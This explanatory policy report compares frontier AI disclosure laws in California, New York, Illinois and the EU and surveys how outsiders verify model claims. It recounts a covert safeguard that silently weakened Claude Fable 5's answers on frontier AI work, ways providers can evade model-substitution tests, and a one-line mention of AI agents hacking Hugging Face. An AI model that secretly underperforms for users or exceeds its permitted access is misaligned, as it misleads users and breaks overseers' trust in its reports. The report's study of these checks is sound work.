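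The most important new duty is to hire an independent third party every year to audit compliance. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, imposes this duty on large frontier developers from 2028. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

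The audit works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a competent auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
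3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state.

An audit requirement gives someone outside the company a legal right to see what the public cannot. An auditor could check whether a promised test took place, compare the results with the published summary and read the redacted passages. But the audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework. If that framework sets a very high threshold for dangerous biological abilities, the developer could pass by applying the threshold correctly.

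The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. The ban on result-based fees removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but auditors may still want the developer to hire them again the following year.

Illinois also requires large developers to provide their transparency report summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. This should help researchers compare developers, although summaries leave out detail.

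| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with incident reports also going to the attorney general |
| Normal deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
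| First yearly report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The Illinois start date comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. All three states require 24-hour notice of imminent danger to life, exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and leave it to the attorney general to seek the penalties in the table. Illinois, like New York, also requires developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts. In both states, the body that receives the statement can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file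 it or to correct false information in it.

The similarity is convenient for developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". All three states will also let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent future federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois will accept federal rules only if they include a comparable independent audit.

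However, each state will receive its own confidential reports and may not automatically see those sent to other states. Narayan suggests that the states share these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. According to Kodama and Chen, a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models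 took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The Act sets out these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

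Companies that decline to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which these companies should explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

Most of the safety information goes to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to give the office unredacted access to their safety framework and any updates within five business days of confirming them. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what they submit.

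The European framework must also contain more than the Californian one. Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers, justify the level of risk they accept and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Competitors would value this forecast, so a developer would probably not want to publish it in full.

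Signatories must reassess the framework at least once a year after placing a model on the market. They have to identify any occasions when they did not follow it and explain why. They also report to the AI Office on the risk assessments and safeguards for their models.

European deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, so developers would have to tell the AI Office about a theft they could withhold from all three American states.

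A second chapter covers technical documentation, and AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces its text. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each item. Regulators receive their items only when the AI Office requests them and gives a legal basis and purpose. Developers must proactively offer other items to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products.

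This third group of readers has no equivalent in the American laws. A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model, for example, can ask the developer for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer normally has to answer within 14 days, although it can protect trade secrets. The company may therefore learn things that its own customers cannot.

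The public gets much less information. The AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. Signatories to the Code must also publish contact details for regulators and downstream companies to use. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing the rest of the technical documentation. Its safety chapter provides for public summaries of frameworks and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, a condition that leaves considerable room for judgement.

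Developers must publish more by default under Californian law than under EU law, which requires more disclosure to the regulator. A journalist in Brussels may well learn most from documents that a company published to comply with Californian law. The EU's AI Office can compare the company's full framework with the version on its website, but confidentiality limits what the office can tell the journalist about any difference.

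### Disclosure without routine checks

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it makes companies' promises binding but provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the law a good first step but thinks it would be far too weak as a national standard. The group argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state may act only in fairly egregious cases.

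The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what developers must promise. A developer could publish a valid framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer that discovers a serious risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it unless its own framework requires this.

The lack of a minimum standard may also affect how developers write their frameworks. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much safer for a company than a specific one, such as four weeks of outside testing, which is easy to break and easy for a court to assess. If the law punishes developers for breaking promises but lets them make vague ones, their lawyers will tend to recommend vague wording. New York's requirement to describe practices in detail should help a little.

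The original New York bill would have gone further. Americans for Responsible Innovation presented it as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards, but amendments removed that requirement. The group's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written after all three state laws had passed, complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks.

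This is an accurate description of the American laws. The EU comes closer, because signatories to the Code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Defenders of SB 53 see its modest requirements as deliberate. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an evidence dilemma in which regulating too early may lock in practices that don't work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

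Published frameworks let lawmakers compare several approaches before they choose one, which is a good answer to the complaint about minimum standards. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict catastrophic misuse, and a list of tests fixed in law in 2025 might already look dated.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about checking. Evidence for future laws needs to be accurate, and developers know that what they disclose may shape the rules they later face. "Trust but verify" also depends on government bodies checking what companies claim. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue and requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it creates no routine process for comparing a developer's published summaries with its internal results. Ziosi and her co-authors themselves want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and describe the law as a first step.

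Much of the evidence will go only to officials. Outside researchers will get frameworks and summaries from the developers, plus a yearly overview of incidents that omits company names. If a developer's public account of its safeguards conflicts with what it tells the state about an incident, officials may be the only outsiders able to notice.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider how easily someone other than the developer could verify whether the law covers a particular company or model.

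## Which stage of release triggers disclosure

A developer may use a new model internally for months before anyone else can. SB 53 requires a public report on the model only when the developer deploys it, so the definition of "deploy" determines when the developer must first tell the public about the model's risks. The same question is likely to come up in New York and Illinois from 2027.

### What counts as deployment

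SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

The definition sets no minimum number of users. A developer that sells access to a single customer has deployed the model and must have its transparency report online by the time that customer can use the model. When Anthropic gave its first Glasswing partners access to Mythos Preview, it published a system card. SB 53 very probably required a public report of some kind, since the partners were mainly using the model to find flaws in their software.

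It can be unclear whether the exception for evaluation applies. For example, a developer might give a bank free early access in return for weekly feedback on the model's mistakes, while the bank also uses the model for real work. The developer could say that the main purpose was evaluation, and few outsiders would know enough to disagree.

Internal use does not count as deployment, however many employees use the model. For large developers, it triggers only a duty to send confidential risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Only staff there with a specific need to know may read them.

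This duty covers "any assessment" the developer has made, so a developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter might have nothing to send. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". But SB 53 does not define "extensively" or specify how often the developer must repeat the assessment.

### One model from training to withdrawal

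Imagine a large frontier developer, Alder, with a new model, Heron. SB 53 would apply as follows:

1. In January, Alder starts training Heron. Its published framework applies to the model from the start, including the part on protecting unreleased weights from theft. Alder does not have to tell anyone that Heron exists.
2. In May, Alder's engineers start using Heron all day to write code and run experiments. Alder owes the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, but the summary could arrive three months later. The public still has no way of knowing about Heron.
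3. In July, two outside evaluators test the model. This is not deployment, so Alder owes no new report. If the evaluators found something alarming and Alder cancelled the release, it would never have to publish a report on Heron.
4. In September, Alder gives fifty partners a version with few safeguards. This is the first deployment, so Alder must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments and of the evaluators' involvement. It must state any restrictions that apply to users generally, but it does not have to name the partners or list the special terms that some of them get.
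5. In November, Alder releases Heron to everyone, with added classifiers that block requests about hacking and biology. It is unclear whether Alder owes a second report. Heron is arguably no longer a new model, and the classifiers may not make it a "substantially modified" one.
6. The following January, Alder loosens the biology classifier without retraining the model. A new report is due only if this is a substantial modification. Users may notice fewer refusals, but they cannot tell whether Alder changed the model or the filter, or what it tested first.
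7. In June, Alder withdraws Heron from all its customers. SB 53 does not require it to tell the public why. Alder's staff can keep using the model, and the state would continue to receive any summaries in confidence.

The first public report on Heron appears four months after Alder's staff began to rely on the model. By then, the engineers may have used it to write the security software that protects the model's weights.

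The general release in November brings in by far the most users, yet it may be the only release in the example that requires no report. Most developers would publish a new system card anyway, because customers expect one. But if Alder relied on its September report, that report would describe a different configuration from the one the public was using. Alder would also have to avoid presenting the old results as a description of the new product, because of the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

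The September report could also contain very little. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) normally requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a frontier model's first release outside the company. Google may skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. SB 53 has no exception for small releases, but it requires developers to summarise only the assessments they conducted under their own frameworks. A developer with a similar exemption could therefore have to produce a report with no new capability assessment to summarise.

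### Does a changed safeguard make a new version?

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they use.

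The wording of SB 53 can be read either way on whether changing a model's safeguards counts as modifying the model. The law's rule for counting training computation refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that modifying a model means training it further. But the law defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that works out from its input what to produce. A classifier that decides which answers reach the user could be part of that system.

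An earlier version of the vetoed SB 1047 used clearer wording. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it defined a "post-training modification" to include removing safeguards against hazardous misuse and giving the model access to tools. SB 53 has no such list. A developer could argue that lawmakers deliberately narrowed the idea, but it is at least as likely that they meant to leave the question to the frameworks.

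The frameworks do not settle it either. Google's has the clearest test, though Google uses it to decide when to repeat a capability assessment. A later version of a model needs another assessment if both of these are true:

- It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

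Under this test, loosening a filter would not count by itself, because it does not make the underlying model more capable. Google classes filters, monitoring and user checks as "deployment mitigations" and may update its assessment of them after release. If a model has reached one of Google's critical thresholds, an internal body reviews any material change to the safety argument for that model. The framework does not require a new public report as part of that review.

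If Google has already measured what a model can do without filters, loosening a filter does not invalidate that measurement. But it may well change what a malicious user can get from the product, which matters more to the public.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a broader test. The company will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples include further training, riskier uses of the model and a serious incident. Lifting an important safeguard could easily meet this test even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

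However, OpenAI applies the test only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. The same document is its framework under SB 53, but it has no separate test for California's "substantially modified" models. This may matter little for products OpenAI sells worldwide, but it would matter for a model offered only to American partners, which might never come under the European rules.

xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, lists similar occasions for another look, including an updated model, a serious incident and riskier use. On these occasions it "may" run smaller tests to decide whether to update its report, which is hardly a promise. xAI also counts giving full functionality only to trusted parties as a way of reducing risk. By that logic, opening the full version to everyone would remove a safeguard, but the framework does not specify whether that calls for a new report.

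Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws. It has also proposed a federal rule under which developers would update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. Congress would need to define "substantially modify" if it wanted the rule to cover changes like the one Anthropic made to Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

Requiring a full report for every safeguard change would be a bad rule. Developers adjust classifiers often, sometimes to block an attack that is already spreading, and an urgent fix might have to wait for the paperwork. A dated public log of safeguard changes would take much less work, and researchers could use it to identify which version they had tested. Developers could publish new reports only for large changes, such as lifting all the biology safeguards for a new group of users.

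### Placing a model on the European market

In the EU, the main trigger for disclosure is "placing on the market". Under the AI Act, this means making a model available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Releasing a model to only fifty partners could therefore count, if those partners are in the EU.

*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, written by the law firm CMS soon after Mythos Preview's partner-only launch, considers whether the Act applied to the model. CMS has little doubt that the model was capable enough to fall into the Act's category of systemic risk, but is less sure that Anthropic had done anything in Europe that would make the Act apply.

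The Act also applies to some companies outside Europe when people use the output of their AI systems in the EU. CMS finds it unclear whether this would cover a model that Europeans could not access but that someone elsewhere used to hack European computers.

Anthropic might also have qualified for an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably was not that kind of testing.

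This last point is doubtful. Glasswing's partners were looking for real flaws in software that millions of people depend on, more to fix the software than to improve Mythos. It is hard to call that testing before release, especially after the programme expanded in June. If any of the new partners were in the EU, the argument from geography would be weaker too.

The general release of Fable 5 made the question less pressing for Anthropic, because it put the same underlying model on sale worldwide. The question could easily arise again if another company releases a model only to partners.

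Timing also differs. According to CMS, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must complete a full systemic risk assessment two weeks before they place a model on the market. To sell Heron in Europe in November, Alder would therefore have to finish that assessment in October. If all fifty of its September partners were American companies working in the United States, Alder would already have published a report in California without having placed anything on the European market, and the EU's AI Office might first learn about Heron from Alder's website.

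### The case against waiting for release

Release is a convenient trigger for disclosure because developers already test their models and write system cards before a launch, and a launch usually has a clear date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 partly because it focuses on deployment.

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist, and employees may give it access to systems that no outsider could reach. Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If a developer's internal models are far ahead of its products, its public reports will leave out the models that matter most. The law may also encourage staff to act as if the danger begins at release.

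A release trigger also adds work just before launch, when companies are often in a hurry because a rival is about to launch something similar. A document required for launch will get done on time, but perhaps not well, and safety researchers may spend the final week filling it in when they could be investigating a strange test result.

Although requiring a report before launch rushes the work, it gives safety staff some influence over the launch decision, because the company needs them to finish the report. If the report were due a month after launch, they would lose much of that influence, and customers would already be using the model when a bad result arrived.

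There are several alternatives, and developers already use versions of some of them.

A developer could report on **fixed dates**, such as every quarter, and cover all its frontier models, including those that only its staff use. This would reduce pressure at launch and make it harder to hide a model by never releasing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for recurring Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, redactions and external review. The policy is voluntary and separate from the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

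The drawback is that a model released the day after one report could reach millions of users before the next, almost three months later. Scheduled reports may also contain little new information. Under its framework, OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. These exceptions avoid unnecessary updates, though a company that releases models often could use the second one repeatedly.

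**Capability thresholds.** Reports could instead be due when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, whether or not the developer has released it. This trigger is the one most closely tied to risk. Google already aims to share information with governments if a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

The developer would normally run the tests that decide whether it had crossed the threshold, and it might prefer not to test thoroughly. Regulators would also have to choose the right threshold. One set too high would let a dangerous model remain secret, while the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a legal definition drawn too broadly would burden relatively benign models. Release dates are a cruder measure, but they leave much less room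 for dispute.

**Disclosure of internal use.** A rule could require developers to announce a model once their staff had used it heavily for, say, three months. Companies would resist this because competitors would learn what was coming and thieves might try to steal the model. A rule that applied from the first day of internal use would also move the pre-launch rush to before that day. Delaying publication would reduce these problems, as would limiting the rule to models well ahead of anything on sale. But if AI progress sped up a lot, a report delayed by a few months could be useless.

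A short report at launch combined with fuller reports on a schedule would probably work better than either alone. The launch report would describe the model to users. The scheduled reports would cover internal models, and the developer could send sensitive parts to the government first and publish them later. SB 53 already has both elements, but its scheduled summaries stay confidential indefinitely.

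### Checks before staff use and disclosure of automated research

Some developers have begun to treat internal use as a stage that needs its own approval. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Its May framework had covered internal use only "in some cases", in connection with models that get around human oversight.

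Once a model reaches certain thresholds, Google requires approval for what it calls high-risk internal deployments, such as using the model to build the company's security infrastructure or to automate AI research. For misuse by people, its framework requires this approval only before external release, because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk from its own staff.

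These reviews could stop a dangerous model earlier than a transparency report would, but outsiders learn nothing from them unless the company publishes the results. OpenAI's reviews would become legally binding if the company wrote them into its SB 53 framework.

Several groups want developers to disclose their internal use of AI to develop better AI. A model that speeds up research could help produce its successor before the next scheduled report is due. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers file disclosures about this use with the federal government every quarter and whenever there is a material change. The second trigger is useful because it would apply between quarterly reports and without a product launch.

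The disclosures would be confidential and are meant to keep the government's standards and reviews from missing important advances inside the companies. Under the same plan, if other measures failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt a system's development or internal use as well as its release. To do that, the government would need to know the system existed.

The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies publicly share information about trends and risks in the automation of their research, and that Congress pass transparency rules on how they manage those risks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a related OpenAI plan for federal regulation would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. The institute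 objects that the plan lists obligations without spelling out the earlier steps that many of them depend on.

A developer could report how much of its code AI writes, but that figure might rise quickly while research sped up only a little. One of Google's thresholds is a more direct measure, which a model reaches when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. To judge this, Google may use information about its own research progress, which outsiders do not have. A government that received only Google's conclusion could not check it.

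## What users and researchers can test for themselves

Anyone with an account can check some of a developer's claims about a released model. One well-recorded example is enough to show that Claude Fable can fix a particular bug, or that its biology filter can fail, whatever the developer has published.

Claims that something is rare or impossible are much harder to check. If a researcher has 1,000 conversations with a model and never catches it being deceptive, the true rate of deception could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model that has ten million conversations a day would be deceptive in 30,000 of them. A model's failure at a task is also weak evidence that it can't do the task, since someone else might get it to succeed with better instructions or more attempts.

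Ordinary users also get whatever configuration the developer serves that day, filters included.

### Two models behind one score

Because a weaker model may answer the requests that Fable's classifiers flag, a test of Fable can produce a score that belongs to neither model:

observed score = (1 − f) × main model's score + f × fallback model's score

Here f is the share of test questions that the classifiers redirect. If the main model scores 80, the fallback model scores 50 and f is 0.4, the observed score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68.

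Someone who sees only the score of 68 can't determine the main model's score or how many questions were redirected. A main model that scored 72.5 would also produce a 68 if the classifiers redirected 20 percent of the questions.

To separate the two models, a tester needs to know which one answered each question. The responses Anthropic sends to business customers show this. The tester can then score the main model on the questions it answered and run the fallback model on the whole test by itself.

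The tester still doesn't know how the main model would have done on the redirected questions. If it scored 80 percent on the 60 percent of questions it answered, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 48 to 88 percent. If only 5 percent of questions were redirected, the same score would give a range of 76 to 81 percent. To narrow the range further, the tester would need a version of the model without the filter, which the public can't get.

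Anthropic's system card for version 5 contains a real example. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9 percent of its attempts, so the formula predicts a score of 86.9 percent, but Fable scored 84.3 percent.

The formula is exact only if each model's score comes from the tasks it handled. The published scores for Mythos and Opus cover the whole test, and the redirected tasks were probably harder than average. If Fable matched Mythos's 88 percent on the attempts it kept, the redirected attempts averaged only about 70 percent. Opus also took over tasks that Fable had already started, which may have hurt its performance, and some of the gap could be chance. Anthropic could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing each task's result and noting any fallback.

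A small difference between a published score and the score someone else gets by repeating the test means little. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81 percent, and Anthropic got 83 percent using the same test software and settings.

The public cannot repeat some tests even when no safeguards block them. For example, some problems in GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long texts, exceed the length limit of Anthropic's public service.

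### The safeguard that users could not see

A tester can't apply the formula without knowing when a safeguard has intervened. Fable 5 had one safeguard at its launch on 9 June 2026 that gave no sign when it intervened.

Anthropic disclosed it in the 319-page system card. Fable would give less effective help with building frontier AI models, including the design of AI chips and the systems that run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It would still answer, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic named three possible methods:

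- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** alter the values that the model computes on the way to an answer, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** retrains the model's behaviour by adjusting only a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The company has since removed the passage from the card, but Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

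Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried for people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

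The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust Fable in his field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for hacking and biology.

The policy affected far more people than the 0.03 percent figure suggests. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning had to wonder whether Fable could have given a better one. A researcher comparing how well several models write training code could have published a wrong result for Fable without noticing.

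*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had kept a safeguard hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard gives people much less to work with, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release Fable sooner and block very few harmless requests.

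Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off when it gave up the secrecy, warning users that they might see more false alarms. But a false alarm that users are told about does much less harm than a bad answer given without notice, because they know to try another model.

Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for hacking and biology. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions entirely. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

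Outsiders would have struggled to find the safeguard on their own. If it affected 0.03 percent of requests, they would have needed to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request. For n requests, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ.

Sending 10,000 requests is affordable. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If each request used 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, the experiment would cost $550.

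A user who receives a weakened answer can't distinguish it from an ordinary poor one, and a single poor answer proves nothing. Suppose the full model solves 80 percent of a certain kind of task and the weakened one solves 60 percent. A tester would have to try about 80 tasks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A tester sending random requests would need about 270,000 of them to get 80 affected answers, and wouldn't know which ones they were.

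Targeted testing is more likely to detect the safeguard. If it affected half of all requests about pretraining systems, five such requests would have a 97 percent chance of triggering it. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the effect was. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and they sent an average amount, the safeguard affected about 30 percent of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share lower, but still far above the overall 0.03 percent.

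The tester would also need another model's answers for comparison. Mythos might have worked, but few people had access to it. The next best option was to compare Fable with Opus 4.8 on both frontier AI development and ordinary programming. If Fable did better on programming but worse on AI development, that would be suspicious, although Fable might also be less capable at AI development.

According to the revised card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. A user might have noticed these failures but would probably have reported them as a bug. The critics learned about the safeguard from Anthropic.

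### Checking which model is answering

Users of other models have a more basic worry about whether they are getting the right model at all. Many companies sell access to models that others have released for download, such as Meta's Llama. A company can cut its costs by serving a smaller model without telling customers, or a quantized one, whose weights it stores less precisely to save memory. Customers' software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and each company's service for a particular model is called an endpoint.

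Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. For each prompt, the tester collects about 10 answers from the endpoint and 10 from a trusted copy of the model.
3. The tester compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which they match.
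4. If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, the endpoint may be running something else. To rule out chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a gap this large appears.

In trials with models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent. They then used it on 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang disclosed that he had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

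A failed test shows that the answers differ, not that they are worse or that the company is cheating. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

The test also works less well against a provider that tries to evade it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test did no better than chance when a provider used a quantized model for only 20 percent of requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because models can rarely state their own size correctly and a hidden instruction can make them give a false name.

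Cai and colleagues got better results from log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. But providers often withhold them, and the tester still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test could reliably catch a provider determined to cheat, and saw more promise in hardware that can prove which model it is running.

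Newer tests catch smaller substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs each answer through the tester's own copy of the model and measures how surprising the text is. Differences in settings between honest providers tend to make all the answers a little more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The method adjusts for the general shift, then counts the answers that remain unusual.

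With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a provider that swapped in another model 10 percent of the time, in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, detected none of the substitutions they faced at that 10 percent rate when calibrated for the same range of honest settings. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7 percent on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

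The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. The method almost never caught it when its developer served it with default settings and longer answers. This is also one of the more likely substitutions, because an old release is often good enough that customers don't complain.

In 79 to 99 percent of audits, Mei and colleagues' method also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to every request. *AgentProv* (2026) describes the same problem with other text-based tests, which can wrongly flag honest providers for substituting one model for another. It proposes testing which tools the model uses, such as a search engine or a calculator, and reports detecting substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

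*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of requests a provider diverts to another model. A change of settings alone produced an estimate of 4 percent. When the provider had completely replaced the model, the estimate was 53 percent instead of 100. The method can therefore flag possible diversion, but its estimates should be treated with caution.

These tests all need a trusted reference. A customer who buys Fable through another company could use Anthropic's own service as the reference. But nobody outside Anthropic can check that service in the same way, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights.

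Outsiders can check whether a closed model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts for which two possible first words of the answer are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can stop one of those words from appearing, so the tester only has to repeat a few of these prompts and check whether both words still appear.

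Monitoring of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected lasting changes at 8 of them. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to another. Checking an endpoint hourly would cost about $0.52 a year on average.

That estimate applies to cheap models, because Chauvin and colleagues left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. Fable costs about 60 times that. Their method can also detect a change but does not show why it happened. It probably would not have caught Fable's hidden safeguard, because a few one-word prompts are unlikely to trigger a filter for questions about pretraining.

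Monitoring is useful even when the developer is honest. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### When a test no longer gives the same result

Fable 5 was the newest public version for less than three months, until Fable 5.1 came out. Even within one version, a score can change while the main model stays the same. In the example below, the main model always scores 80.

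| What the developer changes | Share redirected | Fallback model's score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 50 | 68 |
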